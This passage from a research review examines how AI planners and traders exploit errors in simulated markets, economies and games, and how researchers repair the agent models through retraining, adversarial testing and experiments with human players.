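The repairs address the first two. Version 1 gives the network more information, including the imbalance and volume over ten price levels, price changes over the last one and five minutes, and the amount of recent trading. Version 2 is version 1 without the imbalance at the best prices, the input that the imbalance strategy exploits.

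Version 3 replaces all the imbalance inputs with one that covers a random number of price levels, from one to five. This makes the input harder to manipulate. In the training data, the best prices usually held between 200 and 1,500 shares in total, while the best five levels held between 2,250 and 8,000. An order for 200 shares can therefore double the volume at the best prices on a quiet day, but it adds less than a tenth to the volume over five levels.

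They retrained the network for each version and replayed the naive market maker and the imbalance strategy. The paper graphs the profits and describes them in the text as follows.

| Version | Imbalance strategy | Naive market maker | Realism in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Profit | Steady profit | Good |
| 1: more inputs | About break-even | Loss | Similar, with slightly better prices |
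| 2: exploited input removed | No longer controls the price | Slight loss, highly variable | Worse; prices move more than 20% from the day's opening |
| 3: random number of levels | Substantial loss, highly variable | Substantial loss, highly variable | Better than version 2, but prices still move about 10% |

The repair in version 2 made the model worse in another way. The imbalance at the best prices helps predict price movements, and the network's use of it had kept prices realistic. Removing it stopped the exploit but also produced price trends that the real stock didn't have.

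Coletta and colleagues consider version 3 the most robust because both strategies lose the most money on it. But a market maker that never adjusts will lose money in any market with strong trends, because it keeps buying while the price falls and selling while it rises. Version 3 has stronger trends than the real market, so some of the losses may come from this new error rather than from more realistic traders. The evidence that version 1 is a real improvement is stronger, since it removed the profits without making the prices less realistic.

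### What replaying old strategies can't show

Coletta and colleagues trained the learning trader only on the original network and didn't retrain it on any of the repaired versions. They also didn't replay the third exploit, since the pricing rule behind it hadn't changed. Their evidence of robustness comes entirely from two fixed strategies they had designed for the original network.

Testing the repaired networks with only the old strategies is like correcting the simulated workers' response to a 100% tax without checking whether the planner would now choose 99%. The repaired networks have new inputs, such as the amount of recent trading, which a new strategy might exploit instead. Tests with the old strategies would not reveal this, because those strategies don't adapt.

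The repairs may therefore be overfitted to the strategies that prompted them, and the experiment couldn't have detected this. An obvious next step would have been to train the same 15-action trader on version 1, and researchers have since done the equivalent with Go programs. A trader with different actions, particularly one that can place orders inside the spread, would be an even better test.

The study completed one pass of the repair loop and part of a second. It found exploits, diagnosed them and repaired the model, but it didn't search for exploits again, so it doesn't show whether the loop would have converged. Each repair required choosing new inputs, retraining the network and having people review the results, because no single score could measure how realistic a market was.

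Two of the four faults remained unfixed. To fix the pricing rule, Coletta and colleagues suggest that the simulator place orders relative to an estimate of the current price that a single order can't shift. They leave the choice of estimate to future work.

One proposed remedy for the lack of outside traders is to search for exploits during training. Learning traders would try to make money from the network, which would be trained both to look realistic and to keep their profits low. These two aims would be difficult to balance. A network trained only to keep profits low could learn to move the price against every trader, which would make it fully robust to exploits but useless as a model of a market.

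They also suggest that a trading firm could use a better reference, its records of what its own strategies earned on real exchanges. The firm could run the same strategies in the simulator and adjust the network until the profits were similar. This would measure the value gap directly, at least for strategies the firm has already used, and would detect a simulator that is too hard as well as one that is too easy.

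### Later simulators

*INTAGS* (Wei, Coletta and colleagues, 2023) took a step towards training with an outside trader. It measured how closely a simulated market resembled a real one while a trader interacted with it, and used that measure to train the simulator. The aim was to make the interaction look real, which is related to, but different from, making exploits unprofitable.

Tests of interaction have since become more common. *LOB-Bench* (2025), a standard set of tests for order-book generators, measures how prices respond to single events as well as the usual statistics. *DiffLOB* (2026) imposes conditions such as unusually high or low liquidity on a generator and compares the results with real periods that had similar conditions. The problem also occurs outside finance. *MiniCorp* (2026), a simulated business world for training AI agents, uses the term "simulator overfitting" for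 agents that learn patterns found only in the simulator. Its designers check whether the whole simulated market responds to decisions as real markets do, because rules that are each sound may still produce unrealistic results together.

The most thorough recent test, *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026), found large errors in five neural generators. It ran each generator on five stocks and inserted a large order split into 100 pieces. In real markets, the effect on the price grows roughly with the square root of the order's size, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. The growth rates measured in the generators imply that it would move the price between 2.4 and 5.4 times as far. Real prices also reverse a third to a half of the move after the order is complete, and none of the generators showed a credible reversal.

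The researchers repeated each test with the inserted orders hidden from the generator, to separate its response from the mechanical effect of using up shares in the order book. Most of the price movement came from the generator's response. Models that matched the historical data better did not consistently respond more realistically to the inserted orders. For Microsoft shares, the best-matching models tended to be further from the square-root law, while for Google shares they tended to be closer to it.

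These errors also complicate the preference for a hard simulator. The simulator exaggerates how much a large purchase moves the price, which makes the purchase look too expensive, so this market is too hard for a pension fund. But in 20 of the 25 cases the simulated price also trended more than the real one, which could give easy profits to a trader who follows trends. A planner will find the strategies for which the simulator is too easy, even if it is too hard for others.

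Nigmatulin et al. and Noble et al. both used fixed orders or strategies chosen in advance, rather than training a trader to search for exploits. This approach can measure a known kind of error precisely but is less likely to find an unknown one.

*Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues, 2026) trained an order generator against a critic network rather than a trader. The critic learned to distinguish generated orders from real ones, while the generator learned to produce orders that the critic would classify as real. This improved realism in isolation by about 17% on days not used to train either network. The paper leaves the effect of a trader's orders on the price to future work.

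Bismuth and colleagues' training runs show what could go wrong if traders replaced the critic. In a trial of three runs, realism improved for the first 15 to 20 steps and then declined because the generator began exploiting weaknesses in the critic. By step 50, one run was 25% worse than before training and the other two had lost roughly all their gains. The critic received the stream of orders but not the resulting order book, and the error in the spread grew by 34% even in the versions the researchers selected as best. They chose these versions using a separate measure of realism that the generator had never trained against. Researchers who train a generator against traders could take the same precaution by reserving some traders for the final test.

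## Simulated economies with tax and interest-rate planners

Repairing an agent model one exploit at a time is slow, and the stock market study ended before anyone searched the repaired model for new exploits. Researchers who simulate tax and interest-rate policy have tried two alternatives. One gives the simulated people goals instead of fixed rules and lets them learn how to respond to each policy. The other leaves the simulated people unchanged and trains the policy to work despite errors in the model.

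### Taxpayers who learn

*ABIDES-Economist* (Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues, 2024) describes an interest-rate planner that Hinterlang and Tänzer built in 2021. The planner learned inside a neural network fitted to past US data, where it met its inflation and productivity targets better than common interest-rate rules did. But the network captured households and firms only through patterns in those data, so it could not represent how they would react to an unfamiliar policy. Lucas described this problem, and one answer is to simulate people who also learn.

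*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) uses a planner to set income tax in a simulated economy. In the main simulation, four or ten people with different skills move around a map, gather materials, trade them and build houses for income. Each person gains utility from money, with less from each extra unit, and loses utility from labor. A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. Every year the planner can set a new tax rate for each income bracket, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among everyone. The planner's reward is social welfare, which in one version is equality multiplied by productivity.

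If the simulated people follow fixed rules, the planner maximizes W(p, b), where W is welfare, p is the policy and b is their behaviour, which stays the same under every policy. If they learn, the planner maximizes W(p, b(p)), where b(p) is the behaviour that serves them best under p.

This is hard to train because every change in the tax alters which behaviour pays. If the planner moves too soon, it scores policies against people who haven't adapted yet. If people face the full cost of labor and taxes while they are still bad at earning, they may give up on work before they learn to do it well. Zheng and colleagues therefore staged the training:

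1. People learn to earn income while the simulation gradually introduces the cost of labor.
2. The simulation phases in taxes at highly random rates, so that people learn to respond to many different tax schedules.
3. The planner begins to optimize the rates while people keep adapting.

The first test was a one-step economy, where each person chooses only how much to work. The planner arrived at nearly the same tax rates as a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which is optimal in that setting. In the larger simulation, on a map with four people, the planner beat the Saez formula by 12% on equality times productivity and by 8% on a second measure of welfare. It did this even though the simulated people learned, without being programmed to, how to game the tax system to pay less.

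Those gains were measured inside the simulation, so they are not evidence about the value gap. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying the results to any real economy.

### Exploits that survive learning

Zheng and colleagues also write that their approach does not suffer from the Lucas critique. It does remove a whole class of exploits at once, as the earlier tax example shows. Suppose the analysts replace their straight line with a worker who chooses hours h to maximize take-home pay minus a cost of effort:

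(1 − t)h − h^(1 + 1/ε) / (1 + 1/ε).

The best choice is h = (1 − t)^ε, where t is the tax rate and ε measures how strongly hours respond to pay. At a 100% tax, hours are zero for any positive ε. This removes the exploit, and similar ones at 99% and 98%, even if no one has noticed them.

The analysts still have to choose ε. A value of 0.437 reproduces the recorded work level of 0.8 of full time at a 40% tax, and stays within 0.01 of the records at every lower rate. The planner picks a tax of about 70% and predicts revenue of 0.414, but real revenue at that rate is 0.280. Learning has cut the value gap from 0.500 to 0.134, but the government would still collect less than it does now. More training wouldn't help, because the simulated worker has the wrong goal and already responds to it perfectly.

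The published simulations give workers different goals. Zheng and colleagues assume that the burden of labor grows in proportion to the amount of work, while Dwarakanath and colleagues assume that it grows with the square of hours. Workers with these different goals can respond differently to the same tax, even if both groups learn perfectly.

The choices available to simulated agents are also assumptions. Zheng and colleagues' taxpayers can't emigrate, retire or hide income, so a tax that would drive real people to do those things may look harmless. *EconGym* (2025), a testbed that covers a wider range of economic problems, makes the related criticism that several earlier platforms simulate only taxation, and that policies designed for a single issue often fail in settings where several issues interact.

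*LLM Economist* (2025) avoids some of the hand-written goals by having language models play the workers. Each worker gets a biography based on census statistics, and its satisfaction depends partly on a language model's judgment. This makes the workers more varied, but the analysts must now assume that a language model told to be a 50-year-old plumber will react to a tax as a real plumber of that age would.

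How simulated agents learn also affects the result. Shi (2025), in *Can an AI Agent Hit a Moving Target?*, simulated households that learn how much to consume, store and hold as money, then raised money supply growth from zero to 1% a day. Inflation rose to 1% when the households explored new choices a lot, but settled at around 1.5% when they explored less. Reducing exploration, which is a setting of the learning algorithm, therefore increased the policy's apparent effect on inflation by half.

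A simulated economy may also have several outcomes in which everyone has finished learning. *Finding General Equilibria in Many-Agent Economic Simulations Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curry, Trott and colleagues, 2022) extended the AI Economist's staged training to 100 workers, ten firms and a government. Without the staging, the economy easily got stuck in a state where nobody worked or produced anything. To check that learning was complete, Curry and colleagues looked at how much one type of agent could still gain by changing its behaviour while the others kept theirs. This is a useful test for a repair loop, because a planner can exploit agents that haven't finished adapting. But they found a range of stable outcomes in economies with an export market, and note that the starting point and the learning algorithm can affect which one the agents reach. A policy may therefore do well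 in only some of these outcomes.

### A firm that learned to hold down wages

A learning agent is also an optimizer, so it can exploit errors in the rest of the simulation. *From Individual Learning to Market Equilibrium* (Zhang and Chen, 2025) reports a clear case in a standard model of hiring.

The model has many small firms that pay to advertise vacancies. Market tightness (θ) is the number of vacancies per unemployed worker. When θ is high, vacancies are harder to fill and wages are higher. No single firm is big enough to change θ, so each takes it as given. With Zhang and Chen's parameters, the equations have one steady state, in which θ is 0.767 and 3.3% of workers are unemployed.

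Zhang and Chen then used reinforcement learning to train a single firm in a simulation of the same economy. Tightness settled at around 0.1, which implies unemployment of about 7% under the model's equations. The firm's rewards had levelled off, so insufficient training was unlikely to explain this result.

To diagnose the problem, they compared the condition under which the learning firm gains nothing from one more vacancy with the same condition for a small firm. The learning firm's condition had extra terms, all containing the effect of its own vacancies on θ. The simulation calculated θ from this one firm's vacancies, so the firm could advertise less to lower θ and, as a result, the wages of everyone it employed. This would make sense for the only employer in a town, but the model was supposed to represent a competitive market.

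The repair holds θ fixed while the firm trains. The simulation then computes what θ would be if every firm behaved as this one has learned to, and the firm trains again with the new value. This repeats until θ stops changing. The process is certain to converge if a change in the assumed θ always leads to a smaller change in the resulting θ. Zhang and Chen can't prove that this condition holds for a neural network, but θ did settle across five independent runs.

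This repair alone made θ too high, so a second change multiplied the cost of a vacancy by 1 + r/λ, where r is the interest rate and λ is the share of jobs that end each period. This raised the cost from 0.273 to 0.463. θ settled near 0.767 with both changes, but stayed far too low with only the higher cost.

The first repair is convincing, but the second is doubtful. Zhang and Chen argue that the learning firm ignores the interest it could have earned on the money it spends on vacancies. But the firm already discounts future profits at about the interest rate. Let c be the cost of a vacancy and q the chance of filling it, so that hiring one more worker costs c/q. In the next period the worker brings in an extra profit m, and also saves the firm (1 − λ)c/q in hiring, because most workers stay. The firm should hire until

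c/q = [m + (1 − λ)c/q] / (1 + r), which gives m = (r + λ)c/q.

This is the condition in the economic model, with the interest included and c unchanged. Zhang and Chen omit the interest because they compare steady states, which leaves out the delay between paying for a hire and profiting from it. The higher cost therefore counts interest twice. It may have brought θ to the right value by cancelling some other error, such as imperfect training. A test with a different interest rate could show whether the repair works in general, but they report only one set of parameters.

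They could tell that something was wrong because the model is simple enough to solve exactly. Most simulated economies have no exact solution to compare against, so a tightness of 0.1 might be mistaken for a real result. A planner testing hiring subsidies could then recommend a large one to correct a shortage of vacancies that a competitive market wouldn't have. The AI Economist could have a similar problem, because only four people trade in it and each may be able to move the price.

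### Training the policy against altered models

The second approach is to look for a policy that does well even though the simulated people are wrong in some unknown way. The planner maximizes its lowest score across a set of altered models, and an adversary searches that set for the model in which the current policy does worst. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up to the AI Economist, lists such adversarial methods among the ways to make its policies more robust.

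In *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2021) combined this with taxpayers that learn. Real taxpayers may have slightly different goals from the simulated ones, may fall short of their best response, or may care more about the long term. They proved that all three cases belong to one set of behaviours, in which no taxpayer could gain more than a limited amount by switching actions. They trained the tax policy against the worst behaviour in such a set, which also guards against the problem of several stable outcomes. In the AI Economist's simulated economy, the resulting policies improved welfare by up to 15%, even with kinds of taxpayers that were absent from training.

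Agrawal, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Design in Agent-Based Simulators using Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tested the approach on a complex macroeconomic simulation with households, firms, a central bank and a government. They first trained policies by ordinary reinforcement learning, then altered the simulation to imitate the differences between a model and a real economy and ran the policies again. Small alterations noticeably reduced performance, which Agrawal attributes to the policies' sensitivity to errors in the environment's parameters.

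They then tried several kinds of adversarial training and found two schemes that made the policies more robust, both to the kinds of alteration used in training and to kinds that weren't. Robustness to unfamiliar alterations matters more, because analysts can't train against an error they haven't thought of. Still, every alteration was a change to the same simulation, and a real economy could differ from it in ways that none of the altered versions do.

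In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (2026), the planners are language models that learn economic policy in simulators. One hypothesis is that training them on several economic models will help them in an unfamiliar one but can't remove misspecification.

In the tax example, much depends on the set of altered models. Suppose the analysts keep the original line, in which people work 1 − st at tax rate t, and let an adversary choose the slope s. The slope estimated from the records is 0.5. Revenue always falls as the slope rises, so the adversary picks the steepest slope allowed.

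| Steepest slope allowed | Tax chosen | Real revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no adversary) | 100% | 0 |
| 0.55 | 91% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.333 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.219 |

A range of 10% around the estimate barely helps. A maximum slope of 1 happens to give the best tax, but a maximum of 2 gives a tax that raises less than the government collects now. The analysts also have no good reason to allow a slope of 1, which contradicts their records. The model's error is that it misses a change in behaviour above 40%, which a different slope can only approximate.

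### Hostile traffic

*World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a driving study, applies this approach to behaviour more varied than one slope. The researchers started with a driving program and a model that predicts how other road users move, and turned a copy of the model into an adversary. In each scene, the adversary selects one or two of the other road users and moves them to cause trouble, for example by boxing the car in. To measure how much each attacker contributed, the researchers compared the attack with a rerun in which that attacker behaved normally. They then froze the adversary and trained the driving program against it, with a penalty for driving worse in normal traffic.

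| Simulated test | Original program | Hardened program |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen scenes | 91.23 | 91.24 |
| Hard scenes | 77.45 | 80.05 |
| Rare, difficult interactions | 34.89 | 40.70 |
| Hard scenes with hostile traffic | 71.71 | 74.53 |

Scores improved most on rare interactions, which came from a separate benchmark, so the program had learned more than how to beat one adversary. The best hand-written program still scored higher on that test, at 45.93. The hostile traffic lowered the hardened program's score by 3.14 points and the original's by 4.15.

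Without the penalty for worse normal driving, the score on randomly chosen scenes with traffic that reacts to the car fell from 90.71 to 88.60, below the original program's 90.04. Training the adversary and the driving program in alternation was worse than training one after the other. It took more than twice as much computation, and one run in three failed.

Nie and colleagues trained the adversary against the original program and completed only one round. A new adversary trained against the hardened program might find other weaknesses. They also acknowledge that the attacks are only as realistic as the traffic model and don't cover every situation.

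### The model is still wrong

Hardening can produce a good policy, but it does not make the agent model more accurate. In the tax example, an adversary with a maximum slope of 1 leads the planner to the right tax of 50%, but the original line still predicts that a 60% tax would raise 0.42, when the real figure is 0.32. The structural repair described earlier, which bends the line at 40%, gives both the right tax and the right revenue at 60%. Without that repair, analysts have to harden a new policy for every new question and guess each time how wrong the model might be.

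This matters less for the car, which loses little by learning to avoid a manoeuvre that no real driver would attempt, as long as it still drives well in normal traffic. But a government that bases its taxes on simulated workers who respond to them twice as strongly as real ones could lose revenue every year, and nothing in the simulation would reveal the mistake.

The adversary's choices could help with repairs if someone examined them. An alteration that badly damages a policy points to an assumption the policy depends on, which is worth checking against data. But the adversary can choose only among the alterations it has, and it looks for the most harmful one, whether or not it matches reality. In the tax example, it would always pick the steepest slope, which would not reveal that people's behaviour changes above a tax of 40%.

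## Two economic games: retraining simulated players on people who met the AI's policy

Few governments would impose a 70% tax to see how people respond, but in a game, researchers can test whatever rule a planner proposes on a few hundred people, pay them a few pounds each, and retrain the simulated players on what the people did. Researchers at Google DeepMind have completed this repair loop with two games. In one, players share the returns on an investment, and in the other, they look after a common resource.

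### An investment game with a vote

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) uses a four-player game. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive an equal number each, from 2 to 10. Each player decides how many coins to put into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution rule then divides it among the players.

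The policy in this game is the redistribution rule. A group plays ten rounds under one rule and ten under another, and each player votes for the rule they would rather play again. The group then plays four more rounds for money under one of the two rules. Each rule's chance of being used equals its share of the votes, so players have a reason to vote honestly.

The planner competed against three hand-written rules. The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share of the fund. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times their own contribution. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, so someone who gives 4 coins out of 4 gets as much as someone who gives 10 out of 10.

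Suppose the three poorer players have 4 coins each and contribute them all. The table shows how many coins each player has at the end of the round, including any they kept.

| Rule | Richest player gives all 10 coins | Richest player gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Richest 8.8, others 8.8 | Richest 14.8, others 4.8 |
| Libertarian | Richest 16, others 6.4 | Richest 10, others 6.4 |
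| Liberal egalitarian | Richest 8.8, others 8.8 | Richest 10, others 6.4 |

Under both egalitarian rules, the richest player does better by giving nothing, which leaves the other three worse off. The libertarian rule makes contributing worthwhile for everyone but leaves the poorer players, who hold three of the four votes, well behind the richest. To win votes, a planner has to take from the richest player without discouraging that player from contributing. How much it can take depends on how people react, so the agent model matters a great deal.

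Koster and colleagues trained a neural network with a memory to imitate people in pilot games. It receives the coins, contributions and payouts of all four players and predicts how likely a person is to contribute each possible number of coins next. A separate formula determines the votes. The more a rule pays a simulated player relative to that player's starting coins, the more likely the player is to vote for it.

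The planner, another neural network, learned a redistribution rule by trial and error over simulated games. In every simulated election, its rule competed against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a tournament of hand-written rules among the simulated players. The learned rule was broadly liberal egalitarian, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins.

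New people then played under the planner's rule and one of three rival rules. The planner's rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule.

### Real votes against simulated ones

Winning these elections doesn't show that the simulated players were accurate, since a planner could beat three simple rivals with a fairly poor agent model. It is more informative to compare the real votes with the simulated ones, which Koster and colleagues' preprint lists in its supplement. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, the planner's rule received these shares:

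| Coins for the richest player and for each of the others | Simulated votes | Real votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 51.3% | 43.5% |
| 10 and 4 | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 10 and 6 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| 10 and 8 | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| 10 and 10 | 51.9% | 64.5% |

The simulation predicted a narrow win in every row, but the real results ranged from a clear loss to a large win. Across all three rivals, the planner's rule did better with people than with simulated players in 11 of 15 comparisons, so the simulation usually underestimated it. The largest overestimate is in the first row, where the value gap is 7.8 percentage points and the predicted winner lost. Some of this may be chance, because the 372 votes in that row came from only 93 groups, and players in the same group vote on a shared experience.

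The voting formula is one possible cause. Koster and colleagues analysed the real votes and found that payouts relative to starting coins predicted votes against every rival, as the formula assumes. But against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules, the absolute size of the payouts also mattered, as did something outside their analysis. A voting formula based only on relative payouts is therefore misspecified. They don't report repairing the formula or training a new planner with a repaired version.

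### The same planner with rational players

Koster and colleagues trained a second planner on a different agent model, in which simulated players pursued higher earnings instead of imitating people. These players knew the redistribution rule exactly. After each round, they adjusted their contributions in whichever direction would have earned them more, assuming the others would not change theirs. They voted by the same formula as the imitation players, and the planner's design and training were the same. Only the way simulated players chose their contributions differed, so the comparison is a controlled test of a wrong agent model.

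When players had unequal numbers of coins, the planner trained on rational players paid mainly the three poorer players, apparently a good way to win three of the four votes. When people played under this rule, the richest player soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank and everyone lost, including the poorer players. When 736 people tried both planners' rules, 57.2% preferred the one trained on imitation players.

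The rational planner's rule is an exploit, which is odd because a rational player should also stop contributing to a fund that pays nothing back. The simulated players may have learned too slowly. According to the supplement, Koster and colleagues chose the rational players' learning rates partly so that their behavior would settle near the end of the ten rounds. A planner could therefore collect coins from a simulated rich player for several rounds before that player had fully adjusted, whereas real players stopped contributing quickly. If so, the error was less in assuming that people are selfish than in assuming that they learn slowly. Koster and colleagues didn't test this, but it would be easy to test by making the rational players learn faster and retraining the planner.

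When all four players received 10 coins, the two rules did about equally well. The one trained on imitation players got 71 of 148 votes, or 47.9%. This helps locate the error, because training on the rational players produced a worse rule only when players had different numbers of coins. Someone repairing the rational players could start with how a rich player responds to bad treatment and leave the rest alone. These simulated players may still have been inaccurate under equality, in ways that made no difference to the best rule.

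The votes don't locate the error more precisely than that. The rule trained on imitation players won 55.4% of the votes when the others had 2 coins each, 51.4% when they had 4, 66.7% when they had 6 and 64.5% when they had 8. If the rational players simply became less accurate as inequality grew, the rule's lead should have been largest at 2 coins, the most unequal case. With fewer than 40 groups in each case, the differences could be partly noise.

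Other work suggests that simulated players don't always have to imitate people. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews a project, published as *The Good Shepherd* (2022), whose planner trained on simulated players who learned for themselves, with no human data. The planner adjusted its rule slowly, over many batches of new players who each adapted quickly to it. The resulting rule encouraged contributions in the investment game, including from real people. The two results don't conflict, because getting people to contribute is a different aim from winning their votes. But they suggest that the failure of one set of rational players is weak evidence against rational players in general.

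### Seven rounds with people

Democratic AI used the full repair loop, retraining its simulated players on people's games. Koster and colleagues write that they repeated the loop to reach their final rule, but they don't say how many times, or how well the earlier rules did. Their pilot data include games under earlier versions of the rule. People also played under an earlier version in the study that supplied their first published experiment, but the paper omits the votes on that version. Readers therefore can't tell whether retraining ever removed an exploit.

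Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, report much more about the rounds of a similar loop in the same game. They wanted to start without any hand-written rival or any assumption about what people want. This makes the beginning difficult. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the problem as a paradox, since a good rule requires accurate simulated players, but making those players accurate requires data from people who have played under a good rule. *HCMD-zero* approaches both gradually:

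1. Groups of people play two blocks of ten rounds under the planner's latest rule and vote for the block they preferred.
2. The researchers retrain the simulated players on the data from every round so far.
3. The planner improves its rule by competing for simulated votes against a copy of itself.
4. If the new rule is no better than the earlier ones, the loop ends. Otherwise, the researchers recruit new people.

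Both blocks in step 1 use the same rule, so they differ only in how people happened to play. Those differences are still enough to train a network to learn which outcomes people like. This network, which replaced the voting formula in Democratic AI, bases its votes on the whole record of coins, contributions and payouts, so it could in principle learn that absolute payouts matter.

The loop ran for seven rounds, with 73, 45, 51, 101, 53, 49 and 42 groups, or 1,656 people in total. Balaguer and colleagues limited the planner to 2,000 updates in every round except the last, which had 10,000. They explain that the harder the planner optimizes between rounds, the further the simulated players have to extrapolate from games that people have played. Fewer updates keep the planner closer to the data but presumably mean that more rounds are needed.

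The same precaution would help in the earlier tax example, where the planner jumps straight to 100%. If the government first raised the tax only to 45%, just beyond the rates in its records, it would find people working 0.733 of full time instead of the predicted 0.775. It would discover the error in its straight-line fit without losing revenue, since a 45% tax actually raises 0.330, slightly more than the 0.320 it collects now. Refitting the model to data from each new policy also has a theoretical guarantee under some conditions, described in the section on a simulated helicopter.

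The loop's stopping test is less convincing. Step 4 compares the rules using simulated players, so the loop ends when the planner can no longer improve its score in the simulation. Real people might prefer a rule that scores worse there. Balaguer and colleagues tested the final rule on new people, who preferred it to a strong hand-written rival. Their analysis also found that the rule became steadily more likely to win people's votes during training. This is good evidence that the loop made progress, but it doesn't show that it stopped at the best rule.

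### A common pool that people can exhaust

In the second game, from *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), a planner manages a resource that can run out. The researchers described the resource to players as a field of 200 flowers and the planner as its manager. In each round, the manager divides some or all of the flowers among four players, who each keep some and return the rest. The number of returned flowers grows by 40%, but the field never holds more than 200, and it can't recover once it is empty. The planner aims to maximize the total that the players keep over 40 rounds.

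If everyone returns about 71% of what they receive, growth replaces what they keep. A full field then yields about 57 flowers per round, or almost 2,300 over 40 rounds, while players who keep everything in the first round get 200 in total. But each player gains by keeping more while the others return more. In an example from the supplement, each player receives 50 flowers and they return 14, 0, 0 and 28, which leaves only 58.8 in the field after growth.

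Simple rules work badly here. If the manager always gives equal shares, players who return nothing still get as much as everyone else, and only 5% of groups had all four players active at the end. If the manager gives shares in proportion to what players returned in the last round, a player who returns nothing once gets nothing afterward and so can never return anything again. Under this rule, 60% of games lasted to the end, but none with all four players still active.

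The simulated players were again neural networks trained to imitate people. Koster and colleagues started with 303 games under simple or random rules, trained a prototype planner, and collected another 234 games under the prototype. They then trained the simulated players on all 537 games and used those players to train a new planner, M1. M1 learned to share more equally when the field was full. It shut out players who returned too little, usually for only one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to bring them back. When new people played under M1, they kept about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule and shared it more equally.

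The simulated players predicted this well. Koster and colleagues plotted total earnings, inequality, the number of active players and how long the field lasted for simulated and real games, and the results largely overlapped for every rule. They didn't report a numerical error. The people in the training data had never played under M1, although 234 of their games had used its prototype, which may have behaved similarly in some ways.

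After studying M1, Koster and colleagues designed an interpolating rule that provided a harder test. With R flowers in the field, the rule divides a fraction (R/200)^k of them equally and the rest in proportion to what each player last returned. They tried about a hundred values of k on the simulated players and kept the one with the highest earnings, k = 22. With this value, the rule shares a full field of 200 flowers equally, but the equal part falls to about 32% at 190 flowers and 10% at 180.

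The training data contained no games under this rule. The simulation predicted that groups would earn about as much under it as under M1, and when 40 groups of people played under each, the researchers found no difference in earnings. Groups earned more under both rules than under the proportional rule.

This is also one of the few tests in the literature of whether an agent model is overfitted to its planner. The search for k was a different kind of planner from M1, and the policy it found worked about as well on people as in the simulation. But the test was mild, because a planner that can change only one number has little room to find an exploit. A neural network with a different design, trained from scratch on the same simulated players, would search much more widely.

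### Who gets the credit for the second round?

Koster and colleagues then ran the loop again. They had 453 further groups, including people who had played under M1 and the interpolating rule, which brought the data to 990 games. They trained new simulated players on all of it and a new planner, M2, on those players. In a final comparison with 80 groups per rule, M2 earned more than the interpolating rule, with z = 2.35. (z measures how large a difference is relative to what chance would produce, and values above 1.96 conventionally count as significant.)

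The experiment doesn't establish that the new data improved the simulated players and that the better players produced a better planner, because no group in it played under M1. M1 had only tied with the interpolating rule, which fits that explanation, but there are at least three others.

M1 was tested against the interpolating rule with 40 groups per rule, and M2 with 80. With only 40 groups, the same advantage for M2 would have given a z of about 1.7, which is not significant. The tie in the earlier experiment is therefore compatible with M1 being just as good as M2.

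The networks also changed along with the data. According to the tables in Koster and colleagues' 2024 preprint, the memory in each simulated player grew from 64 units to 512, and the number of training updates more than doubled. The planner drew its simulated groups from eight different players instead of four. M2 also had a larger memory than M1 and trained for longer. Any of these changes could have improved the planner even without data from new games. The gain could also be partly luck, since a z of 2.35 is not far above the significance threshold.

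Two more groups of players would have helped a lot. One would have played under M1, to measure the total gain from the second round. The other would have played under a planner trained with the larger networks but only the original 537 games, to separate the effect of the new data from the effect of the larger networks.

It is also unclear whether the second round had any errors to repair, since M1 had already done about as well with people as in the simulation. If the new data did help, it may have corrected errors that made good policies look too bad. The loop normally misses such errors, but people playing under a separately designed rule, like the interpolating rule, can expose some of them.

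The most useful evidence about repairs would come from the prototype, which trained on simulated players that had learned only from games under simple and random rules. If any planner in this project found large exploits, it was probably the prototype. Koster and colleagues don't report how well it did with people or how well the simulated players had predicted its results. Of the 453 later games, 97 came from exploratory tests before the first published experiment, and the paper gives no separate results for these either. Google DeepMind's *sustainable_behavior* repository contains data and code from the project, so other researchers may be able to supply some of the missing results, for example by training simulated players on the earliest games alone and measuring the error in their predictions for later rules.

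Players earned more under M2 but preferred the interpolating rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. The planner's goal was to maximize earnings, not approval, so this preference does not reflect an error in the simulated players, and retraining them on more games would not change it.

### The price of asking people

Most of the effort in these projects went into recruiting people. Training the networks took less than a day on one graphics processor in the common-pool project and a few hours for the planner in *HCMD-zero*.

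| Project | Rounds of retraining | People | Other effort reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic AI | Several, number not given | 4,776 in the three main experiments | About 4,000 pilot datasets; 8 months of recruitment |
| *HCMD-zero* | 7 | 1,656 | About $40,000 |
| Common pool | 2, the first with a prototype | 4,952 | 15 to 35 minutes per person |

In the table, each round for the common pool is one retraining of the simulated players on games played under a planner's rule. The first round added the prototype's games, and the second added games from the 453 later groups.

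Unlike in the stock market study, nobody had to diagnose an exploit or invent a new behavioural assumption to repair the simulated players, because the networks could learn directly from the new games. Imitation has this advantage only where people can try the policy. Four strangers can play 40 rounds in half an hour, and if the field runs empty they lose only a small bonus. A tax experiment of the same quality would need many separate economies and several years.

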